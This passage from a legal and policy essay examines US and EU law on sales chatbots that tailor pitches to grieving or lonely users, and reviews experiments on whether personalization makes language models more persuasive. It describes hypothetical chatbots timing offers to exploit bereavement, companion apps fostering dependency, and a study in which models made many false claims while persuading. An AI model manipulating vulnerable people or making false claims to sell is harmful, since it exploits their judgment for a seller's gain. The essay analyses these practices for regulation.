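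The FTC's newest theory of deception could apply to paid steering, although that is not its purpose. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026), a summary by lawyers at Covington, explains that the theory extends to "other objectives" that users would not reasonably expect. Users of a general assistant may well not expect it to sell mattresses for a sponsor. A company could protect itself with a prominent disclosure, but not with one buried in its terms of service. The proposal would not help the widow, because she already expects a shop to try to sell her things.

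In August 2026 the FTC finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay $930,000 over charges that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service, "Active Listening," that could tailor ads by listening to people. Because this was a deception case, it does not establish whether a service that really did this would be unfair.

A broader FTC investigation, reported in September, may eventually produce something more relevant (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts, but early news reports did not describe any specific conduct.

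### State laws on chatbots

Utah has gone furthest in regulating the sales talk itself. A 2025 law covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe can provide it. Such a chatbot may advertise a product in a conversation only if it clearly labels the ad and discloses any sponsorship. The company may not use what a user has written to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The law also restricts the sale of users' messages.

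These rules avoid most of the difficulties with the unfairness test, because nobody has to prove that a user was vulnerable, that the ad changed her mind or that she could not have avoided the harm. But they cover very few chatbots. They don't apply to the memorial shop, which does not offer therapy, so it may use everything the widow has told it.

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, has been in force since January 1, 2026, and deals mainly with safety. Companies must tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. An early draft would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people using a chatbot, but legislators removed that requirement.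 The law does not restrict advertising, and it excludes bots used only for customer service.

California's companion-chatbot law does let injured users sue, so they can go to court without waiting for a regulator, as Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. Mills also lists companion-chatbot laws in New York and Connecticut. New York's law, like California's, concentrates on suicide prevention and reminders that the companion is not human. A companion app could follow the main requirements of both states' laws and still sell a lonely subscriber an upgrade when he feels worst.

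State officials have also used their general consumer laws, most visibly against Character.AI, the companion service run by Character Technologies, which is now bankrupt. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a court filing in which 40 attorneys general seek protections for users' private conversations in any sale. Some users had confided in characters that presented themselves as therapists. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports a warning from the Consumer Federation of America that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit those chats. A user who was careful about what she told a shop could still receive a sales pitch based on what she told a "therapist" two years earlier.

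### The First Amendment objection

A company could argue that the Constitution protects its chatbot's sales talk. In a comment on the July proposal, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026) argue that building an AI system involves expressive choices, much like editing a newspaper. They accept that the FTC can police AI companies' billing and marketing claims, but argue that it cannot police "the substance of what their systems say." *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Fentonmiller, 2026) makes a similar case and cites the Supreme Court's decision that video games have full First Amendment protection.

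This distinction is hard to apply to a sales chatbot, because its marketing claims are the substance of what it says. The offer of the urn is probably commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection than other speech, while the conversation about the widow's husband may be fully protected. A rule about the offer is therefore safer from constitutional challenge than a rule about how warmly a chatbot may talk to the bereaved.

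The main precedent is *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corp. v. Public Service Commission* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on electric utilities running ads that promoted the use of electricity. The government may freely ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, it needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. Under later cases, the restriction must reasonably fit the interest but need not be the mildest one possible.

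Two Supreme Court decisions make it particularly hard to restrict tailoring. In *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988), the Court sided with a lawyer who wanted to write to people facing foreclosure, holding that a state cannot ban a letter merely because it is sent only to those most likely to be interested. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), it struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using each doctor's prescribing records to tailor their sales visits. The Court wrote that a state may not silence speech because it finds the speech "too persuasive."

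But the Court has also allowed states to restrict truthful sales talk to people in distress. In *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978), a lawyer went to a hospital and offered to represent an 18-year-old who was in traction after a car accident. The Court upheld his punishment without requiring proof that he had harmed her, because an in-person sales pitch can demand an immediate answer and leave little time to think. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the Court upheld a rule that made injury lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims or their relatives.

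A chatbot is somewhere between a letter and a visitor. The Court pointed out in *Shapero* that a recipient can put a letter in a drawer. The widow can also ignore a chatbot, but unlike a letter, it answers her objections and can store which answer worked.

A state would also need evidence of harm. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court struck down Florida's ban on personal sales approaches by accountants because the state had not shown that such approaches caused any harm. The Florida Bar won in 1995 partly because it had spent two years studying how people reacted to the letters. A legislature that wanted a waiting period for memorial sales would be wise to survey bereaved customers first.

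Utah's law would probably have a better chance in court than Vermont's did. It protects people seeking help with their mental health, whereas Vermont's protected doctors, who are trained to evaluate drugs. Utah's law also lets companies show the same labeled ad to every user. Its weakest point may be an exception that lets a company use what someone has written to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. An outside advertiser could object that the law protects a troubled user from an ad for a meditation cushion but not from one for a more expensive chatbot subscription.

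## European bans on exploiting a consumer's vulnerability

If the memorial shop sold to customers in the EU, the widow could use a rule that fits its conduct much more closely. The UCPD bans aggressive commercial practices, and a court deciding whether a practice is aggressive considers whether the trader exploited a misfortune he knew about. The ban could apply even if everything the chatbot said about the package was true.

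### Undue influence in the UCPD

Under Article 8 of the directive, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice, and is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. A chatbot that makes one polite offer is not harassing or coercing anyone, so the widow would have to show undue influence. Article 2 defines this as exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

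Article 9 lists factors for courts to consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice. Another is whether the trader knowingly used a "specific misfortune or circumstance", grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, to influence her.

That factor fits the widow's case almost exactly, because her husband's death is a specific misfortune and the shop timed its offer to take advantage of it. The shop might reply, as in the Donegal example, that no employee knew about the death. That argument is stronger here than under the rule on vulnerable groups, because Article 9 requires awareness and not just foreseeability. But a shop that writes an instruction for bereaved customers and has software recognize them has arranged to act on that knowledge.

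Power and pressure are harder to show. In *Orange Polska* (2019), a phone company had couriers deliver contracts and wait while customers signed them. The EU's Court of Justice held that undue influence involves pressure that in some way forces the consumer's will, and that a courier does not exert such pressure merely by waiting. He might do so by warning that delaying would mean worse terms or could earn him a bad evaluation from his employer.

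By that standard, a single accurate offer is probably not aggressive, however well the shop timed it. The widow's case would be stronger if she hesitated and the chatbot replied that her husband deserved better, or that the price would go up at midnight. A companion app that told a subscriber how lonely his companion would be if he canceled would appeal to him in much the same way as the courier with the demanding boss. The directive's blacklist bans telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if they don't buy, but a court would have to stretch that wording to cover a chatbot, because a chatbot has no job or livelihood to lose.

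The Commission takes the broader view in its 2021 guidance that a trader who uses information about particular consumers' vulnerabilities may be exercising undue influence over them. In one of its examples, a lender makes offers to someone because it knows that another institution has barred him for not paying his debts. If the Commission is right, knowing a customer's weakness may be enough to give a trader power over her. Lawyers disagree about how far the concept of undue influence extends, and Jakubek (2026), in *The Legal Uncertainty of the Regulatory Regime Governing Online Choice Architecture*, treats this disagreement as one source of uncertainty in EU consumer law. She points out that the uncertainty is a problem for businesses too, because nobody can design a completely neutral website and companies need to know where the legal boundary is.

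A regulator that could not prove pressure could still use the directive's general clause and argue that a decent urn seller does not wait until customers are emotional to bring up the price. Neither route requires the regulator to prove substantial injury or weigh it against the benefits of tailoring, both of which the FTC would have to do under the American unfairness test.

Since 2022, European consumers harmed by an unfair practice have been entitled to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Anyone who buys goods online can also usually return them within 14 days without giving a reason, which would give the widow time to reconsider. However, that right does not cover goods made to the customer's specifications, such as an engraved urn.

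### The two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also prohibits some forms of manipulation. It has applied since February 2, 2025, to companies that supply or use AI systems. The maximum fine for breaking it is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Two of its bans could cover a sales chatbot.

| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
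| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| People protected | Anyone | People who have such a vulnerability |
| Effect on behavior | Material distortion that appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision and changes the decision | Material distortion |
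| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

Both bans apply whether distorting behavior is the system's objective or only its effect. Article 5(1)(a) refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but according to the guidelines that the Commission published in February 2025, a system can use manipulative techniques that no human designed, for example because it learned them from its training data. A company that only told its chatbot to increase sales therefore can't defend itself by saying it never asked for manipulation.

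In the guidelines, the Commission also describes lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotions as well as reason. The persuader is open about what the system is for, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to evaluate it and choose freely. Manipulation usually relies on hidden techniques and benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Personalized advertising is not manipulative in itself, but the Commission's examples of manipulation include a system that tailors highly persuasive messages to someone's personal data or weaknesses, to the point of causing significant harm.

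The memorial shop fares badly under this description. Its information is accurate, but it hides the reason for the timing, and the timing works only if the widow doesn't notice that reason. But very few advertisers explain their methods, and the Act's introductory text says that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative. Whether the shop's tactic is legitimate therefore depends largely on consumer law, here the UCPD.

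### Whether grief or loneliness counts

Article 5(1)(b) protects vulnerable people, but it could apply to the widow only if her vulnerability results from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Act's examples of such situations are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority. Under the guidelines, temporary circumstances such as unemployment and excessive debt can also count.

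The Commission's guidelines then exclude "grievances or loneliness" because anybody may experience these and they are not specific to a social or economic situation. "Grievances" is presumably a slip for grief. The Commission thinks Article 5(1)(a) may still cover exploiting such feelings, but a regulator would then have to prove that the system used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

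The exclusion is not very convincing. Anybody can lose a job too, and being widowed changes a person's social situation in the ordinary sense of the words, and often their income. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so a judge could disagree. For now, though, a company would have some official support for arguing that Article 5(1)(b) protects a man who is in debt but not one who is only lonely. A lonely ten-year-old would be covered because of his age. An 80-year-old widow might be covered if the chatbot exploited something connected with her age, such as failing memory, and not only her grief.

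The requirement of significant harm is probably the bigger obstacle. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines authorities should consider its severity, its duration, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the victim is. Paying €900 for an urn of roughly that value would not normally qualify, though it might for someone with €1,000 in the bank. A companion app is a more likely target because harm can build up over time. One of the Commission's examples is an app that uses human-like emotional cues to make its users dependent on it, with a risk of suicidal behavior.

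The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act left both bans unchanged. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) points out that Article 5(1) was not designed with people's relationships with chatbots in mind. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on September 17, 2026, would begin to address this for children. It would require companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies." Roeingh asks how a company could test for a harm that may take months to appear. Protection for adults would have to come from another proposal.

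### What the Digital Fairness Act would keep

The Commission published that proposal, the Digital Fairness Act (COM(2026) 1100), on November 11, 2026. The act would replace the UCPD with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, cites a timetable under which the whole act would bind companies by 2030 at the latest.

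In explaining its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission says it is carrying over the substance of the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), including the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the blacklist. The UCPD article that contains the general clause also lets advertisers exaggerate, so the Commission does not seem to be planning to ban puffery. Courts would also still have a separate test for vulnerable consumers.

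That test would change, however. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares the old wording with the new Article 5(3), which refers to "disability, age, credulity" and adds any specific misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. The drafters took this addition from the UCPD's list of factors for aggressive practices.

Moving those words would give them a bigger role. At present, the widow's bereavement helps show that a practice was aggressive only if the trader knew about it. Under the proposal, it could also determine whose perspective a court takes when deciding whether a sales message is misleading. If the chatbot promised that a video tribute would "keep him with you forever," a court could consider how people who were recently bereaved would understand the phrase, and whether the shop could have foreseen this. The change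 would also largely settle the disagreement between Ondrejová and the Commission over whether a person's circumstances count.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this change in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. They also welcome a clarification that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision," which unfair-practices law protects. A companion app that manipulated a lonely man into talking for another hour could therefore break the law even if he bought nothing.

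### What it would add on manipulation and personalization

Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under the UCPD or data protection law. Article 10 would apply to any trader with an online interface, including a small shop with a rented chatbot.

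This could help the widow more than anything in the AI Act, because it requires neither significant harm nor a listed vulnerability. The shop would probably argue that an interface means buttons and menus, not the content of a conversation. That would be an odd distinction for a chatbot, which customers use by talking to it. Lawmakers could prevent the argument by mentioning conversations explicitly.

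The rules on personalization are narrower. Article 12 would ban ads based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the consumer is a minor. It would also ban them for adults if the profiling uses especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. If a user told a company's chatbot that she was depressed, the company could not use that to target ads at her. Her husband's death is probably not health data about her, so the article would not stop the shop from using it.

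Article 13 would ban personalized prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Strangely, the memorial shop could not use the widow's grief to set a harmful price for her, but neither article would stop it from using her grief to time the offer. For protection against that, she would have to rely on Article 10 or the general rules.

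The Commission had considered going further. In 2025 it consulted the public about ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states," the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) reported. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but Article 12 does not contain that general ban. The Commission's summary, *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, still lists "unfair personalisation targeting their vulnerabilities" among the problems the act is meant to tackle.

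### AI agents that earn a commission

The proposal is stricter about software that buys things for people. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, explains that Article 26 would cover systems that can conclude contracts for a user without human intervention. When consumers first use such a system, they would have to choose whether to confirm every purchase, only certain purchases (for example, those above a maximum price) or none. They could change this choice at any time.

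This choice would not apply if the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract or has another conflict of interest. The agent would then have to disclose the conflict and get the consumer's confirmation every time. For example, a shopping agent funded by subscriptions could buy detergent by itself, while one that earned a commission on the detergent would have to ask first.

This responds directly to steering, and it gives companies a financial reason to avoid conflicts, since an agent that keeps interrupting is less useful. It may not reduce steering much, however. Participants in the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues also made the final choice themselves, after a chatbot had described the options. A confirmation screen shows the customer that someone has paid for the suggestion, but it doesn't identify any better product the agent left out. Article 26 also seems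 to exclude chatbots that can recommend products but not buy them, and it does not apply to financial services.

### Objections from industry, campaigners and academics

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, thinks the new definition of vulnerability is vague and subjective. Its main worry is that companies expected to foresee addiction or financial distress may have to monitor their users to detect either (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). CIPL warned about the same conflict with data minimization.

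The drafters anticipated part of this objection in Articles 12 and 13, which say that traders need not process extra personal data to find out whether someone is a minor or vulnerable. But CCIA objects to the general test in Article 5(3), and a company could still fear that a court would blame it for not checking. Lawmakers could add a similar sentence to Article 5. That addition would not excuse the memorial shop, which already had the information and based its sales tactic on it.

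European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, has nearly the opposite complaint. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, EDRi policy adviser Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the ban on manipulative interfaces and a new blacklist of ten deceptive designs, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. She objects that the act leaves people to protect themselves from addictive features. Under Article 17, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch for features such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The Commission considered requiring features that hold people's attention to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in.

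Her objection is particularly convincing for companion apps. A man who talks to one every night because he is lonely would have to decide, probably during one of those nights, to turn off the features that make it hard to stop. She also worries that companies could use the off switch as a defense when accused of manipulation. *Digital Fairness Act* (Albert, Sax and Helberger, 2026), a policy brief published before the proposal, similarly traces manipulative design to business models that depend on keeping people engaged, which a switch in a settings menu does not change.

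Domínguez de Olazábal also stresses that vulnerability depends on the situation, and mentions exhaustion, loneliness, financial pressure and emotional distress. The new wording may not cover all of these, because it requires a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity" as to impair judgment. A recent death in the family should qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not, even though a companion app can learn how to profit from it.

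The academic lawyers are more favorable, though they want changes. Sibony and colleagues approve of letting the Commission add deceptive designs to the blacklist without new legislation, but think it should be able to update the whole list, including offline practices. They leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents and personalized prices. Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück and one of the experts in *Digitalregeln*, calls the proposal the biggest reform of European consumer law in 20 years. He likes the proposed rule that a free trial can become a paid subscription only if the customer expressly agrees when the trial ends, but notes that it would not cover trials that cost a token amount. A companion app could avoid the rule by charging one euro for the first month.

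Busch and CCIA also disagree about whether Europe needs the act. CCIA says that it duplicates laws that authorities have yet to enforce consistently, and that several regulators could end up supervising the same chatbot. Busch thinks it fills gaps in the Digital Services Act and the AI Act. CCIA has a point about the number of regulators, and the Digital Services Act and the KIDS Act would take precedence where the proposal overlaps with them. But Busch is closer to the truth in the case of an adult who spends €900 while grieving. She probably can't show as much harm as the AI Act requires, the Digital Services Act's ban does not cover a shop that sells only its own goods, and the UCPD requires a kind of pressure that a well-timed offer may not involve.

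## Experiments on whether tailoring makes a language model more persuasive

In the memorial shop example, a chatbot that waited for bereaved customers to reminisce sold its package to 12% of them instead of 7%. Those figures are invented. A regulator bringing a case would need real ones, because American unfairness law requires an injury and European law mostly requires a practice that is likely to change what people decide. Both will be difficult to prove if tailoring hardly changes anyone's decision.

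### How persuasive a model is, and what tailoring adds

A model can be very persuasive without tailoring anything. Its persuasiveness is the difference between people who receive its message and people who receive none. The added effect of tailoring is how much more a tailored message persuades than an untailored one from the same model:

persuasiveness = E[Y | untailored message] − E[Y | no message]

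added effect of tailoring = E[Y | tailored message] − E[Y | untailored message]

Y is the outcome the researchers measure, such as a change of opinion or the amount someone spends, and E is its average. Suppose 4% of visitors to a mattress website buy something when there is no chatbot, 9% buy after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and 10% buy when the chatbot also knows their age and occupation. The ordinary chatbot raises the purchase rate by five percentage points, and the personal information raises it by only one more. If the company compared only the 10% with the 4%, it would attribute all six points to tailoring, which is six times the actual effect.

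To isolate the effect of tailoring, researchers randomly assign people to a tailored or an untailored version of the same model. Both versions should promote the same thing under the same instructions, but only the tailored one should have information about the person.

Many studies don't compare tailored messages with untailored ones. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes how this can mislead. A team led by Hause Lin ran three experiments in which chatbots tailored their political arguments to preferences that participants had given. When the team later analyzed the conversations, personalization looked like the chatbots' most effective strategy. The team then ran a fourth experiment with an untailored control group and found no significant difference.

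Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and human writers were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Only one of the 12 estimates came from a tailored condition, so the result provides almost no evidence about the effect of tailoring. The results also varied a good deal between studies, and in the published version the researchers caution that they may have had too little data to find out why.

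### What the 81.2% figure means

The tailored estimate in that meta-analysis comes from the best-known experiment in the field. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. (Two of the researchers later worked on the e-book experiments.) Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

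When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who had no such information. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the chance is 50%, the odds are 1, and raising them by 81.2% makes them 1.812. To turn this back into a probability, divide it by one plus itself:

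1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

The chance therefore rises from 50% to about 64%, but from a baseline of 10% it would rise only to about 17%. Salvi and colleagues also express this result by saying that the tailored GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64.4% of the pairs of debates where one opponent was more persuasive than the other.

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) mistakenly describe the figure as an 81.2% increase in the probability of persuasion, rather than in the odds. From a baseline of 50%, that increase in probability would mean a chance of about 91%, while the same increase in the odds gives about 64%.

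The bigger problem is that the comparison changes two things at once, replacing a person with a machine and adding personal information. The experiment also tested each change separately. Compared with a human who had no personal information, GPT-4 without it raised the odds by 21.9% and a human with it lowered them by 15.7%, but either difference could be due to chance.

Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives the added effect of tailoring for GPT-4, an increase in the odds of about 49%. That would raise a 50% chance to roughly 60%. The article originally reported a P value of 0.04 for this difference, just inside the usual limit for statistical significance. But the researchers had made a calculation error, and in an *Author Correction* published in September 2026, they changed the P value to 0.07 and wrote that the comparison does not conclusively show an advantage from personalization.

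The corrected estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. From the same 50% baseline, tailoring might have lowered the chance to 49% or raised it to as much as 69%. With only 150 debates in each of the four combinations, the experiment was too small to determine which. The result doesn't show that tailoring failed, and a seller might find it good enough to act on, but a court should want stronger evidence.

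The researchers also couldn't tell how tailoring would have worked. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the personal information, so they suspect it chose different arguments. It would be useful to know whether a chatbot needs someone's age and education to choose them, or could ask a few questions instead.

### Ads matched to personality

The evidence from advertising looks more favorable for tailoring at first. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues asked early versions of OpenAI's models to write ads for different personalities, such as an iPhone ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet." Participants then said which ad they found more effective and completed a personality test.

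Extraverts tended to prefer the ads written for extraverts, and people high in openness to experience preferred the ads written for them. These preferences largely persisted when the researchers told people that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities. However, matching failed for agreeableness, and it gave messages that encouraged exercise no significant advantage.

Most of these tests compared an ad written for the reader's personality with one written for a different personality. The difference includes any persuasive effect lost to the mismatch. If a shy person dislikes an iPhone ad about parties, an ad written for shy people will do better by comparison, even if it is no more persuasive than an ordinary iPhone ad.

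The researchers also asked what people would pay. In one study, where each participant saw several ads, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay about $33 more for the iPhone in the ad aimed at extraverts. In a stricter test, 320 people saw only one version of each message, as they normally would outside a laboratory. They still found the iPhone ad more effective when it matched their personality, but the match had no detectable effect on what they would pay. So people may recognize that an ad suits them without valuing the phone more highly.

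*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found, in two rounds with 440 and 804 participants, that people rated real political ads from Facebook as more persuasive when the ads suited their own level of openness. It has a similar limitation, because people's ratings of ads are easier to influence than their votes or purchases.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared personality-matched ads written by models with personality-matched ads written by human experts. Participants whose personality fit the ads chose the model's version 51.1% of the time, practically a tie. In a second study, the ads used general techniques such as citing an authority or saying that a product was popular, and people preferred the model's ads 59.1% of the time. The two studies used different ads and different participants, so comparing their results does not establish that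 models are better at general persuasion than at tailoring. Neither study measured whether a tailored ad beats an untailored one from the same model.

If a model can match a human expert at a tiny fraction of the cost, an advertiser can tailor ads for groups too small to justify hiring a copywriter. Tailoring could therefore become common even if it makes each ad only slightly more persuasive.

### A much larger test of political conversations

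Experiments that include an untailored version of the model have mostly found small effects from tailoring. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), the working paper for the debate experiment, summarizes an early experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts. GPT-4 wrote political messages with or without demographic and political information about the reader. The messages were persuasive overall, but using the information made no significant difference.

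Both researchers then joined a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 British adults took part in experiments with 19 models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

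The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the conversations. The simplest was to give the model the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Another was to train models on earlier conversations that included this information along with facts such as age, education and political party. The most elaborate method used a second model to predict which of 12 or more possible replies would most persuade that person.

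On average, personalization added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No personalization method added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares this effect with those of other changes Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (estimate) | 1.59 |
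| Telling the model to emphasize facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Having a second model choose the most persuasive replies, with open-source models | 2.32 |
| Replacing a static message with a conversation, with GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed only in how OpenAI trained them after the initial phase, but that change increased persuasion about eight times as much as personalization did. Training specifically for persuasion was less reliable. With commercial models, unlike open-source ones, having a second model choose the replies added only 0.63 points, not much more than personalization.

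The project was large enough to detect that personalization had a small persuasive effect, which the debate experiment would almost certainly have missed. For a sense of scale, suppose the memorial shop's tactic raised sales by 0.43 percentage points instead of five. The shop would sell 43 extra packages for every 10,000 bereaved customers, instead of 500. This is not a forecast, because a change in opinion may not lead to a purchase. But those 43 sales would still bring in $38,700, which could be worthwhile for a shop that pays almost nothing to tailor its messages.

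The researchers found that conversations were more persuasive when the model made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.30 points, so the effect of personalization was about the same size as the increase associated with one and a half extra claims. But many of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to emphasize information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

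The most effective instruction in the experiments made a model produce many factual claims, some of them false. If a mattress chatbot did the same, a regulator could use ordinary deception law without having to prove anything about the customer's weaknesses. The puffery defense wouldn't help the company much because the claims would be so specific.

The falsehoods did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A shop could therefore keep much of the benefit of a talkative chatbot while limiting it to claims the shop has verified.

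### When tailoring makes a message worse

Yazan and colleagues tested tailoring on a subject participants had no opinion about. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers, and showed them experts' recommendation to set money aside for the risks. An assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated. It always used the same arguments, but in the tailored version it explained them with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Some versions were also warm, with praise and emojis.

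The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring alone made it about 7 points on a 100-point scale less effective at reducing people's confidence in the experts. Warmth alone had a similar effect. The assistant that was both warm and tailored was about as persuasive as the plain one.

The assistant made the tailoring obvious by announcing that it would explain the matter "based on your background." A nurse who is told that a flood barrier is like a hospital ward may wonder why the assistant chose that comparison. The researchers suggest that the tailoring and praise may have revealed an intention to persuade, or that the analogies may have diluted the arguments. The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and when the researchers accounted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant. A company could avoid some of these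 problems by using what it knows about a person without mentioning it.

None of this made a detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation. This shows that a model can change many people's minds without knowing anything about them. It does not show that the assistant led anyone into a bad decision, because the decision had no correct answer and nothing was at stake.

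*Tailored Truths* (2025) also reports that a personalized chatbot was less persuasive in debates than both a simple chatbot and static arguments. A version that combined personalization with statistics was consistently more persuasive than the static arguments, but it differed from the simple chatbot in more than one way, so the result can't be attributed to personalization alone.

Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, chosen because many participants in the earlier GPT-4 debates had changed their minds about them. Texts that GPT-4 had tailored to each reader changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. A smaller model did better after the researchers trained it on persuasive arguments. Since every model tailored its texts, the experiment can't show whether the tailoring failed or GPT-4 wrote unpersuasively. It does show that a model given a personal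 profile may still fail to persuade.

Tailoring can also fail because the reader's profile is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) is unusual in testing this directly. In two experiments with about 650 Americans each, participants read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and could give away some or all of a ten-cent bonus. People wrote half of the posts and GPT-4.5 wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some addressed the reader's own demographic group, and some addressed the opposite group, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for young, secular, left-leaning women.

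The posts by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than those by people. Accurate tailoring helped only in the second experiment. In the first, posts tailored to the wrong group did worse. Ten cents was at stake and posts were limited to 280 characters, so neither result is much evidence of how people would respond to a long conversation about a $900 purchase.

The penalty is still a warning for sellers who rely on guesses. In the earlier example of software that looks for lonely users, four out of five people it selected were not lonely. If a companion app told everyone the software selected that it knew how empty their evenings were, it might put off more people than it attracted. Most real errors would be less extreme than in the experiment, where the false profile reversed almost everything about the reader. A chatbot that responds to what a user has written would also make fewer errors.

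### Reading the body during a conversation

All of these profiles were ready before the conversation began. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested tailoring that can change from one reply to the next. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of them, the model received the measurements and used them to guess the person's state and choose a suitable tone.

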